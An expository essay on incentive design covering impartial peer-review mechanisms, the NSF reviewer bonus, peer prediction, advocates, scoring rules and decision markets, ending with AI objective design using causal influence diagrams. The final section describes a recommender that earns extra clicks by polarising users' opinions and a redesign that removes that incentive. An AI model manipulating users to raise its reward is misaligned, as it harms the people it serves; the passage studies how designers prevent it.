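Another method, by Kurokawa and colleagues, does not use groups. If there are k grants, the funder lists everyone who would be among the top k scorers if the marks they gave others did not count. Nobody can get onto or off this list by changing the marks they give. The funder then runs a lottery in which each person on the list has the same chance of a grant, k/(k + m), where m is the number of proposals each applicant reviews. With 20 grants and seven reviews each, that chance is 20/27, or 74 percent. However, the lottery sometimes selects nobody. If the list contains only 20 people, this happens 26 percent of the time, which few funders would accept.

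### How good the winner is

When there is only one prize and people nominate others, the funder can randomly split the applicants into two groups, let one group nominate, and choose the winner from the other. Researchers measure such a rule by comparing the winner's expected number of nominations with the largest number anyone received, in the worst possible case. This rule, called the partition mechanism, achieves at least a quarter of the maximum, because the most popular applicant is in the group that can win half of the time and, on average, half of that applicant's supporters are in the group that nominates. The result can be as low as a quarter when there is only one nomination, which counts only if the nominator is in the first group and the nominee is in the second. This happens a quarter of the time.

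*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) raised this guarantee to a half with the *permutation mechanism*, which counts more of the nominations. The organiser puts the applicants in random order and makes the first one the provisional winner, with a score of zero. For each newcomer, the organiser counts nominations from everyone earlier in the order except the provisional winner. If that count equals or exceeds the provisional winner's score, the newcomer becomes the provisional winner. The newcomer's score is then that count, plus one if the previous provisional winner nominated them.

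Suppose the order is P, Q, R, S. P has nominated Q and R, Q has nominated R and S, and R has nominated S.

- Q starts with a count of 0, which equals P's score, so Q takes over. P's nomination now counts, and Q's score becomes 1.
- R has one nomination from P, which equals Q's score, so R takes over. Q's nomination now counts, and R's score becomes 2.
- S has one nomination from Q, which is less than R's score, so R wins.

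R also nominated S, but the organiser never counted that nomination. If it had counted, S would have reached 2 nominations and taken the prize, so R would have had a reason not to nominate S. The organiser uses a person's nominations only once that person can no longer win.

No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner will have, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most-nominated applicant. Suppose two applicants nominate each other. A rule that treats them alike gives each at most a 50 percent chance of winning. If one withdraws her nomination of the other, her own chance can't change, so it is still at most 50 percent, even though she is now the only applicant with a nomination.

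These guarantees are low because the worst cases involve very few nominations. For the partition mechanism, Fischer and Klimm's guarantee rises from 0.25 when the most popular applicant has one nomination to 0.375 with two and about 0.44 with ten. If everyone has to nominate somebody, the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 7/12. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) cites a later mechanism by Bousquet, Norin and Vetta whose guarantee approaches 1 as the most popular applicant gets more nominations. Impartiality therefore does little harm to a well-supported applicant, provided that the nominations reflect what people think.

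### Marks that cost nothing

An impartial rule doesn't ensure that applicants mark each other's proposals carefully. An applicant who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer a careful mark to a random or spiteful one. The applicant can also save several hours by not reading the proposals, just as the pollution auditor could stay at home and invent a reading.

Suppose three reviewers choose between a better and a worse proposal by majority vote, and a careful reviewer picks the better one 80 percent of the time. A majority of three careful reviewers is right about 90 percent of the time. If one of them flips a coin instead, that falls to 80 percent, and if two do, to 65 percent, although the rule is equally impartial in every case.

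Fischer and Klimm think it reasonable to assume that people who cannot influence their own chances will nominate whoever they think deserves the prize. This is plausible, since many academics review conscientiously for no reward. But it relies on intrinsic motivation, which a rule for counting nominations can't create. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, warn that requiring authors to review could weaken this motivation and lower the average quality of reviews.

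Applicants may also care who else wins. Olckers and Walsh report that entrepreneurs competing for loans skewed their assessments in favour of friends and family, and note that most theoretical models leave this out. An impartial rule removes only the reviewer's stake in their own success. A reviewer who wants a former student to get the grant still has a stake in the student's mark. The rule may even make favouritism easier, because giving the student a higher mark cannot hurt the reviewer's own chances.

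### The NSF's reward for agreement

In 2013 the NSF tried giving reviewers a stake in good reviewing instead of making them indifferent. It adapted a method that the astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari had proposed in 2009 for allocating telescope time, and used it for one deadline of its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme.

Under the rules in NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, programme staff divided the proposals into groups of about 25 to 40. Each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven others in the same group, and anyone who missed the deadline was out of the competition. A first-place ranking earned a proposal six points, second place five, and so on down to zero. The totals determined the group's overall ranking.

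Each applicant's own proposal could then move up, depending on how closely the applicant's ranking matched the group's. Let Q be the total number of places by which the two rankings differ, counted over the seven proposals. For a ranking that reverses the group's order, Q is 24. If a is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals, the bonus was

bonus = 2a × (24 − Q)/24.

A reviewer whose ranking perfectly matched the group's received a bonus worth about two places. In the NSF's example, the group ranks seven proposals A, B, C, D, E, F, G and a reviewer ranks them D, A, E, G, F, B, C. The differences in position add up to 18, so the bonus is worth about half a place.

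The Gujarat auditors also earned more for accuracy, but the researchers could check their readings against a second measurement of the same chimney. Nobody can measure the true merit of a research proposal, so the NSF compared reviewers with each other. It told them to rank proposals in the order they expected the whole group to choose, not by personal preference. Critics called this a *Keynesian beauty contest*, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people who win a newspaper competition by picking the faces that other entrants will pick.

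The objection is that such a bonus rewards safe opinions. Suppose a reviewer thinks an unusual proposal is the best of seven but expects the group to rank it sixth. Ranking it first moves it up five places and pushes five other proposals down one place each, so Q is 10 and the reviewer's own proposal loses about 0.8 of a place. Merrifield and Saari themselves thought a drift towards "conservative mediocrity" was the greatest potential concern. If applicants expect reviewers to play safe, they may also write safer proposals. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* (2026) argues that reviewers may prefer work that shares their own assumptions, so some pressure of this kind exists even without a bonus.

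The NSF limited the harm by capping the bonus at two places and treating the final ranking as advice to the programme director. But two places can easily determine whether a proposal near the funding line is funded.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the design before the NSF used it, with 25 applicants and funding for about 15 percent of them. In one simulation, a borderline applicant with the fifth-best proposal submitted a reversed ranking to hurt the strongest rivals. This raised the applicant's chance of funding by as much as 30 percent without the bonus, but lowered it by about 8 percent with the bonus. The bonus therefore deterred this crude form of cheating, although subtler forms might still have worked. Even when everyone was honest, the bonus changed some applicants' chances by about 4 percent, because reviewers whose seven proposals happened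 to give a misleading picture of the whole group earned smaller bonuses.

The bonus did little to prevent favours between applicants. In one simulation, a reviewer with the eighth-best proposal put an ally's proposal first and reversed the order of the rest. The ally's chance of funding rose by almost 30 percent, while the reviewer's own chance fell by about 0.3 percent. The partition mechanism would not prevent such favours either, because two friends in opposite groups could give each other top marks without losing anything.

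Naghizadeh and Liu also simulated proposals that divide opinion, with half the reviewers rating them well above their true merit and half well below. The split hurt the best proposals, because enthusiastic reviewers could hardly rank them higher while sceptical ones could rank them much lower. It helped weaker proposals that would otherwise have had no chance. The effect appeared even when all the reviewers were honest, so it comes from averaging the rankings, and abolishing the bonus would not remove it.

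Abolishing the bonus would also bring back the original problem. Aziz and colleagues object that the bonus leads reviewers to guess what others think, but they add that removing it may be worse, because reviewers would again gain by marking down rivals. A funder can avoid this choice by making the selection impartial and rewarding good reviews with something other than a better ranking for the reviewer's own proposal, since that would let the reviewer's marks affect the reviewer's chances.

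### Paying for informative reviews

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. A reviewer can earn the reward by giving a score that helps to predict what other reviewers will report, whereas the NSF's bonus depends on simple agreement.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern designed a version for academic conferences, in which each paper has at least three reviewers. After scoring the paper, a reviewer predicts a second reviewer's score, sees the third reviewer's score and can then revise the prediction. Reviewers earn credits for accurate predictions and for giving scores that help another reviewer predict better.

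Suppose for simplicity that scores are either high or low. Before seeing Anna's score, Ben thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Carla's is high. Anna's is high, so Ben raises his estimate to 80 percent. Under the scheme's logarithmic rule, Anna earns the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability of Carla's actual score to the old one.

| Carla's score | Ben's first estimate | Ben's revised estimate | Anna's reward |
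|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 80% | ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 |
| Low | 50% | 20% | ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 |

If Anna has read the paper carefully and Ben's estimate of 80 percent is right, she earns 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 on average. If she chose her score at random and Ben trusts it anyway, Carla's score is as likely to be low as high, and Anna loses about 0.22 on average. Reviewers are now penalized for careless scores, which impartiality alone could not achieve.

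Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that reviewers do best by working hard and reporting honestly, as long as everyone else does the same. But if Ben and Carla mark at random, Anna's careful reading can't help predict their scores, so it earns her nothing. Reviewers could also all base their scores on something irrelevant but easy to see, such as how polished the figures look, and predict each other's scores very well.

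The method also doesn't entirely remove the reward for safe opinions. Suppose Anna admires the paper but knows that Carla dislikes this kind of work and will probably give it a low score. If Anna puts the chance of a high score from Carla at 30 percent, she expects to lose about 0.5 by reporting her honest opinion and to gain about 0.05 by reporting a low score. A reviewer does best by reporting honestly when her own opinion is her best evidence about the others' scores, which isn't always the case for someone with unusual tastes.

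Authors would use the credits to bid for a limited number of review slots for their own papers, and the bids would not affect which papers the conference accepted. This separates the reward from the competition roughly as an impartial rule requires. Fischer and Klimm likewise suggest combining impartial selection with peer prediction, so that applicants would have no reason to mark rivals down and would have a reason to mark them accurately. They leave open exactly what this combination could achieve.

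*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025), which reports a randomised trial and other experiments, found that judgments of reviews suffer from many of the same problems as reviews of papers, including inconsistency and bias. If reviewers were rewarded according to grades given to their reviews, their rewards would therefore depend partly on luck.

### Reviewing under heavy loads

Applicants increasingly have to review each other because there is too much for anyone else to read. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. They estimate that reviewing the 2026 papers took 184,000 hours, at two hours per review. NeurIPS and two other large conferences, ICLR and ACL, now expect an author of each submission to serve as a reviewer. In 2025, NeurIPS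 introduced sanctions against the papers of reviewers whose own reviews are late or persistently poor.

These sanctions give authors a stake in submitting an acceptable review, which is much weaker than a stake in an accurate one. Accuracy was already a problem. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same sample of papers, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Honest disagreement can explain much of this, so the result doesn't measure how little effort reviewers make.

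Reviewers probably have less reason to mark down rivals as a competition grows. In an NSF group of 25, an applicant's seven reviews covered more than a quarter of the competition. An author who unfairly gets one paper rejected at NeurIPS frees one place out of roughly 7,500, and many other papers are close enough to the acceptance threshold to take it. A careless reviewer saves the same amount of time in both cases. At very large conferences, a partition would therefore remove a stake that is already small, and the lack of any reward for careful reading is likely to matter more. Small specialist fields are different because the same few people compete for the same grants every year.

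The largest test of review by applicants comes from ALMA, an observatory in Chile. Applicants for telescope time each rank ten other proposals, and those who don't finish forfeit their own. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a comparison by Carpenter and Corvillón that covers 8,086 proposals and 80,814 reviews. The typical spread between reviewers' rankings of the same proposal was 2.63 places, compared with 2.59 in a simulation based on panel members' independent scores and 2.40 after panels had discussed the proposals.

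In Balietti's experiment, reviewers agreed less when they were competing, so widespread marking down at ALMA should have made reviewers there disagree more. Disagreement hardly increased, which is mildly reassuring. But ALMA began hiding applicants' identities at the same time, which might have made reviewers more consistent and concealed some of the effect. Reviewers can also agree without choosing the best science.

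Arbuzov and colleagues go further, proposing that each submission supply a reader to rank short summaries of ten papers, and that only the top 30 percent of submissions receive full reviews. In their simulations this takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of six and selects better papers, largely because 20 people rank each summary. The result depends on how well people can judge a summary, which nobody has measured. The simulations also leave out gaming, although they suggest that a partition could stop readers from ranking competitors low. The proposal includes no bonus for agreement, but they acknowledge that ranking short summaries might still favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute.

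## Advisers and forecasters with no interest in the decision

A government thinking of expanding a programme would like advice from someone who doesn't mind what it decides. But good advice usually depends on evidence that takes work to find, and such an adviser, if paid the same fee either way, has no reason to do that work. The grant applicant who reviews rivals under an impartial rule is in much the same position.

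One solution is to make the adviser's pay depend on the decision, which deliberately gives the adviser a stake in it. Another is to pay for accurate forecasts, which is possible only if later events show who was right.

### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

A criminal court tries to find the truth, but it expects one lawyer to argue for the defendant and another to argue against. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains this arrangement in economic terms. The example below uses invented numbers in their model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003).

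A government can raise a programme's budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be good evidence for a rise and, separately, good evidence for a cut. Searching for either costs an investigator $2,100 in time and effort, and succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the government sees evidence on only one side, it changes the budget. If it sees evidence on both sides, the two cancel out and it leaves the budget alone, as it would if it had seen none.

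The government can't observe how hard anyone searched. It also can't promise to pay for evidence, because a court couldn't verify afterwards what the investigator had provided. The government can only make pay depend on its final decision.

| Searches carried out | Chance of a rise | Chance of a cut | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| For a rise only | 30% | 0% | 70% |
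| For both | 21% | 21% | 58% |

A neutral investigator paid a flat fee doesn't search at all. Suppose instead that the government offers a bonus for any change to the budget, and each search costs the investigator $2,100. The first search raises the chance of a bonus from 0 to 30 percent, but the second raises it only to 42 percent, because evidence on the other side often cancels out what the first search found. The second search is therefore worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $2,100/0.12 = $17,500. The government then expects to pay 42 percent of that, or $7,350, for two searches that cost $4,200. A bonus for leaving the budget alone wouldn't help, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

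Now suppose the government hires two advocates and pays one only if the budget rises and the other only if it falls. Each has a 21 percent chance of finding evidence when the other finds none, so a bonus of $10,000 covers the cost of searching. The government expects to pay $4,200 in total and gets the same evidence. If a search succeeds half the time, a neutral investigator who has searched one side gains nothing by searching the other, because the chance that the budget changes stays at 50 percent. No bonus based on the decision will get that investigator to search both sides.

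The bonus also gives the neutral investigator a reason to hide evidence. In 9 percent of cases, a person who searches both sides finds evidence on both and would earn $17,500 by handing over the evidence for only one. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side is also tempted to hide it, but somebody else is looking for that evidence and will be paid for producing it. Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can hide or forge evidence. They also point out that when searching is costly, people look only for information they want to supply, so an advocate would seldom have anything to hide. They cite Milgrom and Roberts, who found that competing interests are especially useful to a decision-maker who is too trusting to consider what an adviser has left out.

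Advocates cost more when the search takes time. Suppose each side can search twice, and the advocate for a rise finds evidence the first time. The advocate for a cut can now at best cancel out that evidence and keep the budget the same, so she will go on looking only if the government also pays her for that outcome. But she can sometimes collect that payment without doing any work, so the other payments have to rise too. If evidence exists half the time and each search finds existing evidence 60 percent of the time, each advocate's expected pay is $12,250 for about $3,570 worth of searching.

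Beniers and colleagues show that the government can avoid this by having the advocates search one after the other. In most European countries, spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut them. The government can set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first one found, and if each searches once, neither earns more than the work costs. The disadvantage is that the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

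All this assumes that the government cannot make payments that depend on the information an adviser provides. *Partisan Advocates* allows such payments and finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial advisers.

### Advisers who disagree with the decision-maker

An adviser may also work hard without a bonus, just to change the decision-maker's mind. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser who wants the decision to be right as much as the decision-maker does, but who starts with a different opinion about the facts. The adviser can put effort into research, and he can withhold the results but can't falsify them.

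Suppose a firm must decide how many units of a new product to make. The firm expects to sell 10,000. For both the firm and its adviser, the loss from a mistake equals the square of the error in thousands of units. Each is uncertain by about 1,000 units, and a market study would have a similar margin of error, so after seeing the study each would move halfway from their own forecast to the study's figure. The table shows what the study is worth to the adviser if everyone will see the result.

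| Adviser's own forecast | Expected loss without the study | Expected loss with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11,000 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 12,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

An adviser who agrees with the firm values the study only because it reduces uncertainty. An adviser who expects sales of 12,000 thinks the firm is about to make 2,000 too few and the study would probably show this. He has seven times as much to gain from the study as the first adviser, so he will put more effort into the research. An adviser who doesn't care how many units the firm makes would value the study at zero.

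The disagreement becomes a problem if the adviser sees the result first. Suppose the study predicts sales of 8,000. If he reports this, the firm will make 9,000, but he would prefer 10,000, halfway between 12,000 and 8,000. The firm will make 10,000 if he says nothing, so he hides the result. If the study predicts 4,000, he reports it. The firm will then make 7,000 when he would prefer 8,000, but if he stayed silent it would make 10,000, which is further from what he wants. If the firm infers nothing from his silence, he hides any result between 6,000 and 10,000.

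The firm can work this out, so it will suspect that an optimistic adviser who reports nothing has found something disappointing, and it will make fewer than 10,000. This gives him another reason to do the research, because having nothing to report will make the firm suspicious.

Che and Kartik conclude that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the firm's does more research but discloses less of what he finds. When the adviser chooses how much research to do, the firm always does best with one who disagrees with it at least a little. An adviser who disagrees slightly hides very little, and his extra research is worth more to the firm than what it loses from the hiding. If the amount of research were fixed, the firm would do best with an adviser who agreed with it.

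An ordinary conflict of interest doesn't have the same advantage. Suppose an adviser also expects sales of 10,000 but would like the firm to make 2,000 more than it can sell, perhaps because his friends work in the factory. If everyone will see the study, it is worth only 0.5 to him, the same as to an adviser with no bias, because he doesn't expect it to bring the firm any closer to what he wants. If he sees the result first, he has a reason to search harder, to avoid the firm's suspicion, but he also hides more. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, a small bias of this kind makes the decision-maker worse off.

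Letting a better-informed adviser make the decision can reduce his incentive to gather more information. In the example, it would reduce the value of the study from 3.5 to 0.5 for the adviser who expects sales of 12,000, because he could order 12,000 units without having to persuade anyone. An influential earlier argument, by Aghion and Tirole, was that people gather more information when they have the authority to use it. Che and Kartik attribute the difference to Aghion and Tirole's assumption that both sides would want the same decision if nobody found anything, so an adviser had nothing to gain from authority unless he had information.

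These results are theoretical and assume that the adviser and the firm know exactly how far apart their opinions are. A firm that didn't know which way its adviser leaned would find his silence much harder to interpret.

### Paying forecasters for accuracy

If the adviser's job is to predict something that everyone will later observe, the principal can instead pay for accuracy using a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to a 1950 article by Brier about weather forecasts.

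A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected payment by reporting what they really believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report lowers their expected payment. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) expresses this with a function G(p, r), the expected payment to someone who believes p and reports r. A proper rule satisfies G(p, p) ≥ G(p, r) for every report r, and a strictly proper rule satisfies G(p, p) > G(p, r) whenever r differs from p. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat fee of $5 is proper. However, the forecaster earns $5 whatever she reports, so the fee gives her no reason to be accurate.

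The squared-error rule is strictly proper. Let the outcome y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster reports a probability r and loses (r − y)². If she believes the probability is p, her expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term. The second term is the square of the amount by which she misreports, so the best report is r = p. If she believes the chance of rain is 60 percent, she expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 60 percent and 0.33 by reporting 90 percent.

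This gives the forecaster a stake in accuracy, like the one Gujarat's pollution auditors had when their pay depended on repeat measurements. It gives her no reason to say that rain is more or less likely than she thinks. It also rewards work. Suppose some research would move her estimate from 60 percent to either 90 or 30 percent, with equal chances. Her expected squared error is 0.24 without the research. With it, the figure would be 0.09 or 0.21, an average of 0.15. If the principal deducts $10,000 times the squared error from her fee, the research is worth $900 to her.

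The principal still has to choose the size of the payment. A payment of $900 is too little if the research costs the forecaster $1,000, and more than necessary if it costs her $100. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a principal who never learns what the information cost, and proposes the contract that limits how badly the principal can do compared with the ideal.

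Forecasters may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to the score. Suppose an engineer forecasts the chance of a flood, and the town will build a wall if she puts it at 30 percent or more. The wall would bring her work worth $500. She believes the chance is 20 percent. With the same $10,000 deduction, reporting 30 percent increases her expected loss by 0.1² of that amount, or $100, so she gains $400 by exaggerating. She would gain by exaggerating from any belief between about 8 and 30 percent. The squared-error rule penalises small lies very lightly, and a small lie is sometimes enough to change the decision.

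*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) dealt with this by compensating experts for decisions they dislike. If the town pays the engineer $500 when it doesn't build the wall, she no longer cares whether the wall is built, and the scoring rule works as intended. The town has to know about the $500, so the method can't remove a stake that a forecaster keeps secret.

### When the forecast guides the choice

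The engineer's forecast can't change the chance of a flood, but the principal may use a forecast about a project to decide whether to go ahead with it. If the project never happens, nobody can score the forecast.

Suppose a principal will fund one of two projects. The forecaster has no preference between them and believes that project A has a 60 percent chance of success and project B a 5 percent chance. The principal will fund whichever project the forecaster rates more highly and score her forecast for that project with the squared-error rule.

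If she reports honestly, the principal chooses A and she expects to lose 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she reports that A has no chance and gives her honest forecast for B, the principal chooses B and she expects to lose 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Her false report reduces the principal's chance of success from 60 percent to 5 percent.

She is unlikely to be caught, because her false forecast was for A, which the principal never tries. Her forecast for B was honest and will probably look excellent when B fails. A principal who reviewed her record over many years would find that the projects it funded had succeeded about as often as she predicted.

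The rule gives the forecaster a stake in the decision because it pays her more when the chosen project is easy to predict. A near-certain failure is as easy to predict as a near-certain success. If even the best project is more likely to fail than to succeed, which must be common among research proposals and new businesses, the worst project is the most predictable. The forecaster then gains by getting the principal to choose it.

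Markets have a similar problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would happen under each option. The principal then takes the option with the best predicted result and cancels all bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm (2010) seem to have been the first to point out that such bets can reward false forecasts.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company chooses between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. Traders earn money by improving on the current forecast for the option the company chooses. If this trader lowers the solar forecast to 1/3 and leaves the wind forecast alone, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast.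 If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and he expects to profit because he thinks the market was wrong about solar.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show how to restore the incentive for honesty. The principal gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability it gave the chosen option.

Suppose the principal picks the project with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other project 10 percent of the time. If the forecaster reports honestly, the principal chooses A with probability 0.9 and divides the forecaster's loss on it by 0.9, so A contributes 0.24 to her expected loss. The principal chooses B with probability 0.1 and divides the loss on it by 0.1, so B contributes 0.0475. The probabilities cancel, so her expected loss is the same as if the principal had carried out both projects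 and scored both forecasts.

| Expected loss | Honest report | Reports 0 for A |
|---|---|---|
| On A, if the principal tries it | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| On B, if the principal tries it | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Principal always picks the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Principal picks it 90% of the time and divides the score | 0.2875 | 0.6475 |

In the last row, the lie about A costs her 0.36, the square of the amount by which she misreported. She can still influence which project the principal is likely to choose, but her expected pay no longer depends on it.

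Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who only has time to mark one question on each exam paper. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the rest. Students do best by working on all the questions equally if any of them might be marked and the assistant gives more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen.

A decision market must give every option some chance of being chosen. If the principal will never take some option, two people who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can lead both of them to reveal what they think of it. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but Chen and colleagues doubt that they would be useful in practice.

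The drawback is that the principal sometimes has to carry out the worse project. In the example, this lowers the chance of success from 60 percent to 54.5 percent. If the principal picks the lower forecast only 1 percent of the time, the chance of success is almost 59.5 percent, but the payments become very uneven. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the principal.

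Suppose the forecaster's payment is $10,000 minus $10,000 times her squared error, all divided by the probability with which the principal chooses the project that was run. The principal chooses A 99 percent of the time, and she then gets about $8,500 if it succeeds and $6,500 if it fails. When the principal chooses B and it fails, she gets $997,500. The average payment is about $17,000, but few organisations would risk paying nearly a million dollars after running a project that everyone expected to fail. A forecaster who dislikes risk would also value this contract at much less than its average, and the proof that she will report honestly assumes that she doesn't mind risk.

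She also has to believe that the principal will hold the lottery. Once the forecasts are in, the principal has a strong incentive to skip it and choose A. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the promise may not be credible. A website that tests two page designs on thousands of visitors loses little by showing a few of them the worse one. A company that will build only one power plant would find it much harder to leave the choice partly to chance.

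Uncertainty about other people's reports can sometimes replace the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) models several people who report at the same time on who is likely to repay a loan, without seeing each other's reports. Each person therefore believes that any of the decisions is still possible. Under certain technical conditions, the lender can follow a fixed rule and still give everyone a strict incentive to be honest. This wouldn't work in Hanson's markets, where the last trader sees all the earlier forecasts.

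### Giving the forecaster a share

A principal who refuses to choose at random can still get good advice without honest reports on every project. Othman and Sandholm considered one expert, projects that either succeed or fail, and a principal who always takes the one that looks best. They showed that no payment rule can make the expert strictly prefer to be honest about every project, but some rules lead the expert to get the best project chosen and to report its chance of success truthfully. The expert's reports on the other projects may be wrong, which matters little if the principal only wants to pick the best.

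Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, extended this to projects with any number of possible outcomes, and found that every rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the principal's project. Suppose the forecaster recommends a project and can buy shares in it, each of which pays 1 if the project succeeds. She can buy fractions of a share, and the price always equals the number of shares she already owns, so it starts at zero and rises as she buys. If she recommends A, she keeps buying until the price reaches 0.6, which is what a share in A is worth to her. She pays 0.18 in total for shares worth 0.36 to her, so she expects a profit of 0.18. If she recommends B, she stops at 0.05 and expects a profit of about 0.001. She therefore recommends A, and the amount she buys reveals how likely she thinks A is to succeed.

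Someone who buys r shares earns ry − r²/2. Twice that amount is

2ry − r² = −(r − y)² + y,

because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. This is the squared-error rule plus a bonus of 1 if the project succeeds. The squared-error rule alone led the forecaster to favour a predictable failure, and the success bonus is just large enough to prevent this. Her expected payment from an honest report becomes p², which is always higher for the better project. So the principal solves the problem by giving her a stake in the outcome that is aligned with the principal's own, where Chen and colleagues solve it by making her expected pay independent of the decision.

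Shares have limits too. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the principal can't strictly reward the expert for revealing anything about the recommended project except its expected value. A company might also want to know how likely a project is to lose a lot of money, but if it paid for accuracy about that, the expert would again have a reason to recommend projects with predictable results. Chen and colleagues' method can reveal the expert's full forecast for every option, and works more like an ordinary prediction market.

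A success bonus also gives the forecaster a reason to care how the principal measures success. If the measure is easy to inflate, the forecaster gains when someone inflates it. Under the lottery, she would have no general reason to prefer a high figure, although once she had made a forecast, she would still want the result to match it.

Shares can also be an expensive way to pay for information. The forecaster in the example earns her 0.18 even if the principal already knew that A had a 60 percent chance of success. A prediction market would pay her nothing for repeating this forecast, because it rewards only improvements on the current one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying experts according to how useful their information is likely to be, which the principal would have to judge before hearing it.

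When there are several experts, the principal generally can't let any of them profit from failure, because an expert who stood to do so would gain by recommending a bad project. This rules out short-selling, the usual way for a sceptic to make money in a financial market. An expert who thinks every option is poor can buy fewer shares, but can't earn more by correctly predicting how badly the project will go.

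## AI systems given no reason to influence a variable

A town can cancel out an engineer's interest in a flood wall only if it knows about that interest. The designers of an AI system have an advantage because they write its objective themselves, so they can define exactly what it means for the system to have no stake in a variable. The system has no stake if no chain of cause and effect runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward.

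### Drawing the incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a test that designers can apply to a drawing. A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes joined by arrows. A *decision node* stands for what the system chooses, a *utility node* for what it earns reward for, and *chance nodes* for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. (An arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe before it chooses.)

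Their main example is a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests. They don't want it to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. Two routes lead from the decision to the reward:

posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it can affect its reward by way of X. This means the reward would differ if the decision could change X while the decision's other effects stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in a diagram with a single decision, this incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the diagram if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

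In the example, a path runs through the user's later opinions, so the system may gain by changing them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no incentive to influence them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this test with intention. It proves that, under the paper's definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility.

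Suppose the system chooses two posts at once. The user has a 60 percent chance of clicking on a gardening post and a 40 percent chance of clicking on an angry political one. After reading one angry post, the user has a 90 percent chance of clicking on the next.

| Posts shown | Expected actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Two gardening posts | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
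| Two angry political posts | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

If actual clicks determine the reward, the angry posts earn more. If the user's opinions had stayed the same, those posts would have earned only 0.8, so the other 0.5 comes from changing the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system then does best by showing gardening posts and gains nothing by changing the user's mind. It still has a reason to find posts the user will like, so this redesign avoids the main drawback of a flat salary.

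The redesign loses some clicks, 0.1 in this example, and removes any reward for changes the user would welcome. If the angry posts were replaced with introductions to chess, which bore the user at first and then become a lasting pleasure, the numbers would be the same and the system would still show gardening posts.

A model of the original preferences also goes out of date. If the user has a baby and wants advice on sleep, the system keeps recommending posts about roses. The designers could update the model with recent clicks, but those clicks partly reflect the posts the system has already shown. The system's recommendations would then again affect its score through the user's opinions, and it could gain by making the user more predictable, much as a forecaster can gain by steering a decision towards a predictable project.

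### What a missing path does not rule out

Removing the path removes a reason to change the user's opinions, but the posts may change them anyway. Someone who sees gardening posts every day may lose interest in everything else. The definition excludes such side effects by design.

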